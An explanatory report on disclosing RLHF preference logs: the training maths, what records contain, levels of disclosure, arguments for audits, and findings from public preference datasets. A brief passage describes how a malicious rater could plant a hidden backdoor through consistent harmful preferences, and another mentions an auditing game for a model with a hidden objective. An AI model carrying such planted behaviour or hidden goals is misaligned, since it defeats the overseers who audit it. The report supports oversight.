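# Transparency of Human Feedback Data: Should Preference Logs Be Disclosed, and What Would an Audit Require?

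## Human feedback records and how they shape a model

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets most of its abilities from learning to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. This first stage produces a program that continues documents, which developers then turn into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Part of post-training uses records of which model responses people prefer. The best-known method for using these records is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people would probably rate highly.

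A human feedback record is a single stored judgement. It consists of the prompt, the responses shown, the rating or choice, and data about who gave it, when and under which instructions. A developer's preference log is the full set of records it holds, including those it later discards. A preference dataset is the processed set of comparisons that the developer trains on or releases publicly. Outsiders almost never see commercial developers' logs. It is an open question whether developers should disclose them, to whom and in what form. The answer depends partly on what a record contains and how much of it remains after processing.

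### From one comparison to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One possible response bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. A warmer response acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run and encourages the user to rest.

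Neither response is wrong. A rater, someone the developer or a contractor pays to compare, score or correct responses, has to pick one. The choice depends on the rater's taste and on the rater guidelines, the written instructions that define a good response. A rater might pick one response if the guidelines emphasize brevity and the other if they mention emotional support.

Both responses in a comparison normally come from a model that has already learned the question-and-answer format. OpenAI published the standard method in 2022 with its InstructGPT model, which was first trained on roughly 10,000 example answers, mostly written by people. Developers prefer to collect comparisons on text from their current family of models, because each model has its own patterns of phrasing and error. A comparison collected on last year's model may therefore be of little use for identifying the faults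 of this year's.

Raters usually answer on a scale, such as a five-point one that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, and its interface also let raters write notes and rate the conversation overall. Outside firms often recruit the raters and deliver the records in weekly batches. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting about six weeks and a small one as costing around $500,000. The first weeks are for calibration, and the developer can expect to discard a larger share of those early batches.

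Before training, developers commonly reduce the rating scale to a binary label, "chosen" or "rejected". The warm response then gets the same label whether a rater found it barely better or far better.

Developers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which response a rater would prefer. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number instead of text. In the final stage, the main model generates responses to another set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps the main model from drifting too far from its starting point. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage.

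No person judges the responses in that last loop. The reward model extrapolates from its training comparisons, so an unintended pattern in the ratings, such as a preference for long answers, can affect responses to prompts that no rater read. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a philosophical paper on whose values the method reflects, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) suggest that raters who prefer short, simple answers to scientific questions may teach a model to give simplified and misleading ones.

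### What the reward model takes from a choice

The usual mathematical link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Adding 100 to both changes nothing.

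Suppose the reward model currently scores the warm response 1.2 and the blunt one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a rater will prefer the warm response. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. If the rater chose the warm response, the loss is −ln(0.69), or 0.37. If the label is reversed, it is −ln(0.31), or 1.17.

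A reversed label also has a larger effect on the model. At a gap of 0.8, the slope of the loss has a size of 0.31 for a label favouring the warm response, which widens the gap, and 0.69 for a label favouring the blunt one, which narrows it. The reversed label's effect is therefore more than twice as strong. The two effects balance when 69 of every 100 labels favour the warm response, since 69 × 0.31 equals 31 × 0.69. If the model were trained on this pair many times, with labels in that proportion, the gap would settle at 0.8.

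That proportion could have several causes. Perhaps 31% of raters prefer bluntness. Perhaps everyone preferred the warm response, and a software fault flipped 31% of the labels. Or the developer may have changed its guidelines partway through, and each group of raters followed the version it had. The reward model would be the same in every case, so no test of the finished model could identify the cause. An auditor could identify it from the records if they still include each rater's identity and the version of the guidelines.

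### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the main model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to maximise expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A number β sets the strength of the penalty.

That problem has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the starting model's probability for each response y, multiplies it by exp(r(y)/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Writing π for the trained model and π₀ for the starting model, one can turn the solution round and read the reward off the two models:

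r(y) = β × ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ( β ln(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ).

With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.8 means that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have risen about 3,000-fold over the starting model. Small changes per token can produce an increase this large, because the probability of a long response is a product over hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words). A relative shift of 2% per token over 400 tokens produces nearly the same increase.

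The largest updates come from the pairs where the model's implied ranking contradicts the label, so wrong labels matter here too. One variant, conservative DPO, assumes that a fixed percentage of labels is wrong. If several raters judged the same items, the log would give a developer some evidence for that percentage in the form of inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters judge the same item alike, usually corrected for chance. But a developer can't tell from agreement alone whether raters differed because someone made a mistake or because they sincerely disagreed.

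According to Lambert, several comparisons have found reinforcement learning slightly ahead of DPO, yet developers still use DPO widely because it is much simpler. The choice affects what an outsider could examine. RLHF produces a reward model that an outsider could test on new pairs of responses. After DPO, they would need the probabilities from both the trained model and the model it started from to reconstruct the implied rewards.

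### What a full record holds

Both training methods need only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response from each record. Much of the rest is useful only for learning how the label came about, and public datasets tend to leave it out.

| Field | What it can reveal | Usual treatment in public datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and both responses | What the rater was judging | Kept |
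| Choice | Which response won | Kept |
| Strength of preference | Whether the margin was narrow or wide | Often reduced to chosen or rejected |
| Pseudonymous rater ID (a code in place of a name) | Whether a few people supplied most labels, and whether each was consistent | Usually dropped |
| Time of the judgement | Rushed work, fatigue, change over the project | Usually dropped |
| Guideline version | Whether the choice followed the rules then in force | Usually dropped |
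| Interface | Position on the screen, type of scale, whether a tie was possible | Usually dropped |
| Model version | Which model generated each response | Sometimes kept |
| Reason for exclusion | Why the developer removed the record | Usually dropped, with the excluded record itself |

Each item in Anthropic's 2022 release of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons is a pair of texts, one chosen and one rejected. Some releases include more detail. Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, released 33,000 conversations in 2023, each with an anonymised user ID, a timestamp and the names of both models. Voters followed their own taste, so there was no guideline version to record.

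The fields are most useful in combination. A rater ID alone shows how many labels each person supplied. Combined with the guideline version, it shows whether a person's choices changed when the instructions changed, which would settle whether the third explanation for the 69% above is correct. The combination also makes raters easier to identify, which is one reason to omit it.

Fuller releases are rare even among developers who publish nearly everything else. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released both fully open human preference data and their methods for collecting it. The largest recent human preference datasets for models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project.

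### Raters, users and AI judges

The standard recipe assumes that feedback comes from paid raters. They work from guidelines, and the developer can ask them for more than a choice. González Barman and colleagues list labels, binary preferences, corrections and comments in ordinary language among the kinds of feedback in use. They also argue that the make-up of the rater group matters, because raters' backgrounds and political views may carry over into the model. Lambert questions whether professional raters follow the instructions or their own values.

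User feedback comes from ordinary users of a product, who click a thumbs-up button or are occasionally asked to pick between two responses. They have no guidelines and decide when to respond, so the records over-represent the users most inclined to do so. Some companies train on this feedback and others use it only to compare models, so a feedback button does not show that a company trains on the clicks.

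AI feedback uses a model instead of a person to compare responses. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. A model then receives a prompt, two responses and one or more of the principles, and picks the response that fits better. In early versions, the developer checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the answer "A" or "B"; newer judge models usually write out their reasoning before choosing. The rest of training works as in RLHF.

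Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while an AI judgement costs less than one cent. At those rates, $500,000 buys at most about half a million human comparisons, or more than 50 million from a model. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has low bias, while AI feedback has little noise but high bias. Independent errors by many raters partly cancel out, but researchers have documented judge models favouring their own style, and a model with this bias repeats the error across records.

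An AI feedback record therefore needs other fields: the judge model's version, the principle it was given and the exact wording of its instructions. A log that mixes human and AI labels without distinguishing them would be very hard to interpret, because high agreement could come from careful raters or from one model repeating the same judgments.

### How much training still rests on human judgement

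Preference data no longer dominates post-training as it did when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Model-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones in the first, instructional stage. For mathematics and code, developers use rewards that a program can check by testing whether the final answer is right or whether the code runs, so no rater has to choose between answers. For example, the Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Tülu 3, released in 2024, on about a million instruction examples, mostly synthetic, then about a million preference pairs built with AI feedback, and then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers.

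However, many requests have no checkable answer, including the panicking presenter's. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preference judgements and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision in such domains. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a response, often written for one particular prompt. Experts can write rubrics, but models now generate many of them, on the common assumption that a rubric derived from a reference answer is roughly as informative as an expert's. Human judgement still enters through the reference answer or the instructions to the model that writes the rubric, but at fewer points, each of which affects more of the training.

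Recent accounts agree that the largest developers still use direct human comparisons. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and that there is little transparency about the process. Lambert reports that leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that synthetic preferences perform comparably. He gives this as a practitioner's impression, without figures, and says that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

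Company documents confirm which kinds of data are used in training, but not in what proportions. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic writes that it engages workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It also describes post-training as aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, the company's published statement of principles. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, on a form that EU law requires, lists preference data from reinforcement learning, feedback from thumbs buttons and synthetic data. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic says the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user feedback and bug reports. All three sources may therefore contribute to current models, but no outsider can say how much each one does.

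Human feedback could strongly influence whether a model sounds blunt or warm even if it made up a tiny share of the training data. The summary for Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text data. A million comparisons of 1,000 tokens each would total one billion tokens, or less than 0.01% of that. The number of human comparisons behind each reward model, and what those reward models were used to train, would therefore be more informative than feedback's share by volume.

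### Levels of disclosure

"Disclosure" can range from a sentence in a system card to a copy of the database. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosures by what the developer hands over. Level 1 is documentation, which describes the data without showing it. Level 2 is data access, which lets someone query or read the records. The scheme covers training data in general, and the last column below applies it to human feedback.

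| Level | What the developer provides | For human feedback, for example |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Documentation of the dataset | Number of comparisons, shares from raters, users and AI judges, filtering steps |
| 1b | Documentation of the supply chain | Vendors, contracts, consent, who the raters were and what they earned |
| 2a | Answers to membership queries | Yes or no: does the dataset contain this conversation? |
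| 2b | Samples or other partial access | A random selection of records with their fields |
| 2c | Full access | Every comparison used in a given stage of training |

The Anthropic summary and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) are examples of level 1. Rater guidelines are harder to classify. Shen and colleagues place instructions for generating a dataset, such as prompts, at level 2b, and by analogy the guidelines belong there too. But a developer can publish guidelines without disclosing any records, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

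Which level is enough depends on the purpose. For a customer who wants to choose products made with fairly paid labour, Shen and colleagues set the minimum at 1b. To judge whether the data represents a population, an auditor needs the full dataset or a sufficiently large random sample, because a description of the sources cannot show how well they cover that population. Statements at the lower levels are also hard to verify. Nobody can tell from questioning a chatbot whether its developer reported raters' pay truthfully, and checking most level 1 statements requires level 2 access, which documentation was meant to make unnecessary.

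An audit, meaning an examination of the records against stated criteria by someone independent of the developer, therefore requires some form of data access, but not necessarily publication. The levels describe what is shared but not with whom, so a developer could give full access to one vetted examiner and only documentation to everyone else.

Even level 2c access can leave out part of a preference log. Shen and colleagues define the level as the entire dataset used for one or more components of training, validation and testing, which excludes records the developer discarded beforehand. If the developer had discarded every comparison in which a rater preferred the blunt response, an auditor with full access to the training data would find that raters always preferred the warm one.

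## The arguments over disclosure

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, surveyed the weaknesses of RLHF, proposed what developers should disclose about it, and gave three reasons for disclosure. First, details of large training runs would show what checks a company normally makes on its models. Second, openness about efforts to reduce known risks would give companies more incentive to make those efforts and help outsiders hold them to account. Third, and most relevant to the paper, researchers would understand RLHF better and could track progress on its problems. A confidential report to a regulator might be enough for accountability, but it would not help other researchers learn how RLHF goes wrong.

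Their checklist covers the whole training process:

| What the developer reports | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The data used before post-training | Biases the model had before any rater saw it |
| How it selected and trained raters | Whether raters might be malicious, unrepresentative or not up to the task |
| How it chose the examples for rating | Whether they were representative and included enough hard cases; for examples from a public app, what protected them from tampering |
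| The type of feedback | Whether a format such as a simple A-or-B choice captured too little |
| Quality control and consistency between raters | Whether the controls worked |
| The reward model's loss function and its treatment of disagreement | How far its assumptions depart from the way people judge |
| Tests of the reward model and the finished model, including deliberate attempts to make them fail | Signs that either one learned the wrong goal |
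| Audits, expected failures and plans for monitoring | Whether the developer knows the risks and is prepared for them |

Casper and colleagues want companies that use RLHF in high-stakes applications to share descriptions or reports "with the public and/or auditors", but they do not ask for the preference log. They leave more specific rules to later work.

Descriptions of this kind can help researchers identify possible sources of bias. OpenAI disclosed that it had selected InstructGPT's raters partly for agreement with its own researchers, and that about half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were aged 25 to 34. Other researchers had found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF. Casper and colleagues could therefore point to the selection of raters as a possible source, but the description was not enough to test this, so they added that the exact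 cause was unclear.

### The case for opening the records

Advocates of openness tend to object to the general secrecy around feedback data, but hardly anyone argues that a company should publish its entire preference log. *The future of open human feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues, 2025) complains that the leading laboratories collect most feedback and keep it "behind closed doors". *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023) rated chatbot projects on several kinds of openness and found that few shared their RLHF data. *Training Data Transparency in AI*, by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, calls for legal standards of "minimum meaningful transparency". It notes that without them, scholars have to study the data of more open developers as a stand-in for everyone else's.

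A more demanding proposal is that developers keep complete records that a qualified examiner can inspect. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) make the strongest case for it in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret tampering with AI systems. They want developers to store training data so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and to log every filter and modification. They also want data from outside vendors to come with a verifiable history. If someone later discovers tampering, investigators could trace it to the step where it entered.

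Banerjee and Aarne write about training data in general, but human feedback is an obvious example. Casper and colleagues describe how a malicious rater could plant a hidden behaviour by consistently preferring harmful responses in certain situations, though they say it is unclear how feasible this is. A summary of quality control would probably not reveal this. Suppose 200 raters share the work equally, two people judge each item, and they agree 70% of the time. If one rater disagreed with the other person on every item, overall agreement would fall by only 0.7 percentage points. That rater would be easy to find in records with rater IDs, but a careful saboteur would be much harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne warn that some manipulated data looks harmless to anyone who reads it.

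Inconsistent answers are another reason to look at individual records. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions without a real opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in one direction rather than cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right, since removing people also changes whose views make up the majority. A developer could truthfully describe this step as "we removed unreliable raters" without revealing how much it changed the results.

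Lambert adds that, because companies keep their RLHF work closed, nobody can measure whether models behave as the raters' instructions specified. If a company publishes its guidelines, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, outsiders can compare them with the model's behaviour. But if the two differ, outsiders can't tell whether the raters ignored an instruction or the training failed to teach it to the model.

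### Who rates, and under what conditions

In an earlier paper, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) mostly list questions that nobody outside the companies can answer. They ask who the raters are, whether the group is diverse, and how many people it would take to represent a population. They ask whether preferences people express at work carry over to ordinary users, and whether volunteers would choose differently. They also ask how the interface affects choices, whether hours of repetitive rating change a person's preferences, and whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values.

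A page of documentation could answer some of these questions, such as who the raters are. Others need linked records. To learn whether repetitive work changes preferences, a researcher would need each rater's choices in order, with timestamps. Some questions would remain open even with the full log. If every rater used the same screen, a researcher could not tell from the records how a different screen would have affected their choices.

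Lambert and colleagues also ask whether developers treat disagreement between raters as noise or as a signal. The answer affects a lot of data, because they report that reward models agree with human judgements only about 60 to 75% of the time. Some of the judgements that go against the reward model will be mistakes, and others will be the considered views of a minority.

### What a rater's judgement is for

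Whether disagreement counts as noise depends on why the developer asked the raters. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Under the extension model, raters apply the developer's views to cases it has no time to judge, and the developer can overrule any judgement it thinks is wrong. Under the evidence model, their judgements are evidence about something independent of the developer, either a fact or the views of a community. Under the authority model, their choice counts because of who they are, much as a jury's verdict does. Coyne thinks raters could have this authority only if they were a random or representative group and the developer had agreed to be bound by their choices.

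In the panicking presenter example, suppose that 69 of 100 raters prefer the warm response. If the raters are extending the developer's views and the developer prefers bluntness, those 69 are mistaken. If they are giving evidence about which response would help more, the majority is probably right, provided the raters are competent and judge independently. If they are giving evidence about public taste, the finding is the 69% itself, and recording only "warm" loses most of that information. If they have authority, their preferences are votes. Majority rule is the usual way to settle a vote, though Coyne says it needs a moral defence of its own.

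Coyne writes about how developers should design the process. The last column of this table gives this report's inferences about what each role would require them to disclose.

| Role of the raters | Suitable design, according to Coyne | What outsiders would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's views | Choose raters who judge as the developer would; test them against its own answers | The guidelines, the developer's answers and the rule for removing raters, with a sample of records as a check |
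| Evidence about facts | Choose raters with relevant expertise; treat agreement as a good sign | Raters' qualifications and their individual judgements |
| Evidence about a community's views | Choose a representative group; keep the spread of answers; do not test for agreement | How the developer recruited the group, who was in it, and every vote, including discarded ones |
| Authority | Choose a random, representative group and accept its decisions | The same, plus the terms the developer agreed to and every case in which it overruled the raters |

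The extension model requires the least access, because the developer openly takes responsibility for the values and the public can judge them from the guidelines. A developer that says the public decided something needs to disclose much more, because outsiders can't evaluate that claim without knowing which votes the developer threw away.

Real projects mix the roles. OpenAI openly treated its raters as an extension of its researchers. It wrote that InstructGPT was aligned to those researchers' preferences, and it generally turned away prospective raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In its 2022 work, Anthropic mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not screen them for agreement, which Coyne classes as evidence. But it also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, which made their judgments less independent, perhaps unavoidably.

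OpenAI told raters to ensure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could interpret these words according to company policy, personal judgement or community standards. Low agreement may then mean only that raters were applying different standards. Publishing the guidelines would let outsiders spot this problem without seeing any preference records.

Coyne's more serious worry is misattribution. A company might present its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while removing those who disagree with its staff. The raters would then appear responsible for the model's behaviour, although the company had kept control. Because the company's description of its raters is itself in doubt, an examiner would have to compare it with the selection rules and the discarded records. This argument for access holds even if the model behaves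 well.

### Three ways a disclosure rule can fail

Shen and colleagues support transparency but think that most rules about training data will disappoint their supporters. They describe three gaps.

The specification gap is the difference between what a rule aims to achieve and what it requires, as when a rule meant to ensure representative data requires only a summary of sources. Statements about user data have a similar problem. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes a Mistral document that mentions "user generated input and output" and a Google document that refers to "user interactions with the model". Neither phrase makes clear whether the company trains on ratings.

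Companies do not always comply with disclosure rules, and enforcement can be weak. Shen and colleagues use American food labels as a warning, because people often propose "nutrition labels" for AI. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped using random samples to check labels, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading ones. Compliance was also limited at first with the European Union's requirement to publish summaries of training data. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported in March that only four providers had published one, all for small or open-source models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published theirs.

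A disclosure rule may change nothing even when companies obey it, a problem known as the impact gap. Readers may not understand the disclosure, or every product may have the same fault, leaving customers with no better alternative. Companies may also change the disclosure without changing the practice. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, since companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting than for under-reporting.

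A developer could easily raise the reported agreement between raters by dropping disputed prompts. Suppose two raters judge each of 100 prompts and agree on 70. If the developer drops 20 of the 30 disputed prompts, it can report agreement on 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, although no rating has changed. That might be reasonable cleaning under Coyne's extension model, but if the ratings are supposed to represent public opinion, the developer has deleted much of the disagreement it set out to measure.

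These are good objections to vague summaries but weaker ones to inspection of the records. An examiner with the discarded prompts would notice the change from 70% to 87.5%. Enforcement might also be more manageable than for food, where regulators face hundreds of thousands of claims, because only a few companies train the most capable models. Agencies would still need expertise that, according to Shen and colleagues, they mostly lack. The paper recommends giving each rule one clear aim, standardising the format and writing for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret the material for everyone else.

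In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) similarly advise companies to ask first who will use a disclosure and for what decision. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope consults for it. For human feedback, the answers differ widely. A researcher studying disagreement needs the individual votes, while a customer concerned about raters' pay does not.

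### Contents without reasons

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that outsiders could not hold the company to account even if they could read every comparison. Knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about why those contents are there or how anyone could contest them. People build datasets through improvised decisions, but the documentation they write afterwards presents these as a neat sequence, so readers no longer see that the decisions could have gone differently.

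In the presenter's case, the records might show that raters chose warm responses after revised guidelines asked for emotional support. They would not show who at the company wanted the change, what evidence that person had or which alternatives the company rejected, though these are the decisions a critic would want to challenge.

Orr is right that the contents of a dataset are not enough, but an examiner still needs them to check the reasons a company gives. If a company says that it removed careless raters, only the records can show whether those people contradicted themselves or disagreed with the majority. Human feedback records can also contain more reasons than a collection of web pages does, such as raters' comments and the grounds for an exclusion. Staff and raters write these entries as they work, so the entries are harder to tidy up later than a report written after the model is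 finished. For decisions made in meetings, an examiner would need other documents, such as successive drafts of the guidelines and dated notes on why they changed.

### Testing the model instead

A developer might reply that the preference log doesn't matter if the model behaves well, because users interact only with the finished model. Shen and colleagues provide the best support for this view, although they do not adopt it. Representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can correct for unrepresentative data, for example by giving more weight to the views of a minority, and can still produce a biased model from representative data. Anyone who mainly cares about bias in the responses should therefore measure the responses.

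For many purposes, testing a model is more direct than studying its preference log. Someone who wants to know whether a model flatters its users can talk to it and find out. But testers find only what their tests cover. Banerjee and Aarne think behavioural tests alone are unlikely to uncover deliberately hidden behaviour, and they recommend combining audits of the training data with examination of the model's internal workings. Training data analysis was one of the techniques used in a blind auditing game run by Anthropic, in which teams searched for an objective the company had hidden in a model.

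Tests also can't show whether a fault came from the guidelines, the raters or the software. They can't reveal other facts about the process either, such as what the raters earned or whether the company overruled people it described as representatives.

One compromise would be to let researchers query the reward model. Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* argues for this because the reward model was the one part of RLHF that researchers had never been able to study substantially. Lambert and colleagues suggest giving it harmful and neutral texts and comparing the scores. They note that outsiders can attack a closed chatbot but not a private reward model, which may be used to train the next chatbot. A forum post, *On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models*, goes further, recommending that developers release such models, partly because this would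 make alignment cheaper for other developers.

Giving outsiders access to the reward model would expose much less personal information than releasing the log, and they could quickly detect a general preference for long or flattering answers. But they couldn't learn from the model why labelers disagreed, and developers who use DPO have no separate reward model to share. Where a general-purpose model grades responses against written criteria, outsiders would need those criteria too.

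### Gaming, copying and private audits

Disclosure could also help attackers and competitors. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their data filters secret, since an attacker who knows how a filter works can design material that passes through it. A user who knew exactly which ratings a company discards could likewise try to produce ratings that it keeps. Casper and colleagues concede that public details could help others build capable systems that people might misuse. Companies also worry that competitors could train on a published log. Vendors may object too, since according to Lambert their default contracts often forbid customers to release the data.

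Some of these dangers shrink with time. Comparisons go out of date quickly, so last year's log would be less useful to a competitor than this year's. Guidelines, well-chosen prompts and filters that the developer still uses keep their value for longer. Casper and colleagues answer that a company can often describe its safety measures without giving away anything others could implement. Where it can't, they suggest private disclosure to auditors.

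One objection to private audits is that they rely on the opaque judgement of outside evaluators. Cotra (2026) raises it in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which concerns the risk that people lose control of AI, where there are no settled methods of measurement and companies rarely make claims that anyone could cleanly verify. She argues that talk of auditing is premature under those conditions, and that safety standards can't develop unless the evidence is open to others.

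Human feedback is in a similar state. High agreement between raters is a good sign under one of Coyne's models and possibly a bad one under another, so a private auditor's verdict that quality was "adequate" would mean very little. The auditor could keep the records confidential and still publish the criteria, methods and main figures. A reader who learns, for example, that raters agreed on 70% of prompts before cleaning and 87.5% afterwards can dispute the auditor's conclusion without seeing the conversations.

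## What researchers found in published preference datasets

Researchers lack access to commercial logs, so they study the preference datasets that companies and universities have released. These studies give some idea of what an auditor could learn from private records. Most rely on a few datasets, which differ a lot in who made the choices and what instructions those people received.

### The main datasets

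The best-known published preference dataset is HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless"), which Anthropic released in 2022 with about 170,000 comparisons. Crowdworkers wrote the prompts and chose between the responses. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) describe how workers produced its two parts in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, workers asked a model for advice and picked the better response. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and then marked the worse of two responses. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined to get more varied results. By 2024, developers had used the dataset to train more than 200 models.

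PRISM contains conversations in which raters discussed values and contested topics, such as abortion and religion, with 21 models. The raters scored several responses at a time on a 100-point scale, and the dataset links each score to a rater. Raters for Community Alignment, who came from five countries, were also told to discuss values. They chose among four responses from a single model told to express diverse values, and some wrote reasons for their choices.

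Arena, also known as LMArena or Chatbot Arena, collects visitors' votes on responses to their own prompts. Two large releases of this data contain about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset uses upvotes on Reddit comments instead of direct choices.

### Looking for preferences without a hypothesis

Researchers usually test a specific hypothesis, such as that raters like long answers, so they can miss preferences they didn't think to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that finds candidate preferences automatically and applies it to seven datasets: the five above, a safety dataset from Peking University and the Tülu 3 mixture.

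A program first converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. The researchers then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that must reconstruct this difference using only about four of its 32 features for each pair. Because so few features are active at once, each tends to represent one recognisable contrast, such as a list against a paragraph. A positive value means that response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that response B does.

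The features have no names yet, so in the second step a language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes how the two responses in each pair differ. Another model tests the description on 300 new pairs by judging which response fits it better. The researchers keep the description only if these judgements correlate with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of a dataset's 32 features pass this test.

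The third step connects the features to people's choices, with the same σ function as in the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z is the value of one feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the data. Including ℓ keeps a preference for long answers from being mistaken for a preference for a feature that long answers often contain. A positive β means people tended to choose the response with more of the feature. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, the predicted chance that a response is chosen.

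Movva and colleagues call the features from the first two steps "measurable preferences" and those that predict choices "expressed preferences". If every response to the panicking presenter were warm, the dataset could not show whether raters preferred bluntness. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, but PRISM's responses differed mainly in style and in whether the model engaged with the question at all, while Community Alignment's differed in content, such as luxury or budget travel. The researchers attribute this to how the two projects generated their responses. The way a developer generates responses can therefore limit which preferences raters can express, and documentation about the raters would not reveal that limit.

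The researchers checked the method by comparing its predictions with those of a reward model trained on the same choices, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The readable features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the features captured roughly two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. The share was 93% for Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, where most of what drives the choices remains unexplained. In Community Alignment, 60% of raters' written reasons matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly selected inactive features.

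### Conflicting preferences

These are some of the larger or more surprising effects:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 points |
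| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

Refusals had the largest effect in the Arena dataset. In the pairs with the highest values for refusal, Movva and colleagues found that one model had typically refused a toxic request while the other had complied, often with sexual or otherwise unsafe text. Voters overwhelmingly chose the response that complied. HH-RLHF crowdworkers, by contrast, preferred responses that deflected unethical requests.

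The Arena votes may accurately record what those visitors wanted, since people who ask for a sexual story probably want one, but they are mistaken when used as an extension of a developer's safety policy, in Coyne's sense. Some developers mix public datasets, and one that combined Arena votes with HH-RLHF comparisons would be training on contradictory labels.

The sustainability result shows why it helps to read the records behind a statistic. About 75% of Community Alignment's raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. In the examples, sustainability was irrelevant to the request. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and received advice to rent or buy second-hand. A reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in answers to questions about it.

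Because the Community Alignment dataset includes rater IDs, Movva and colleagues could estimate how individual raters differed from the overall trend. Most raters preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

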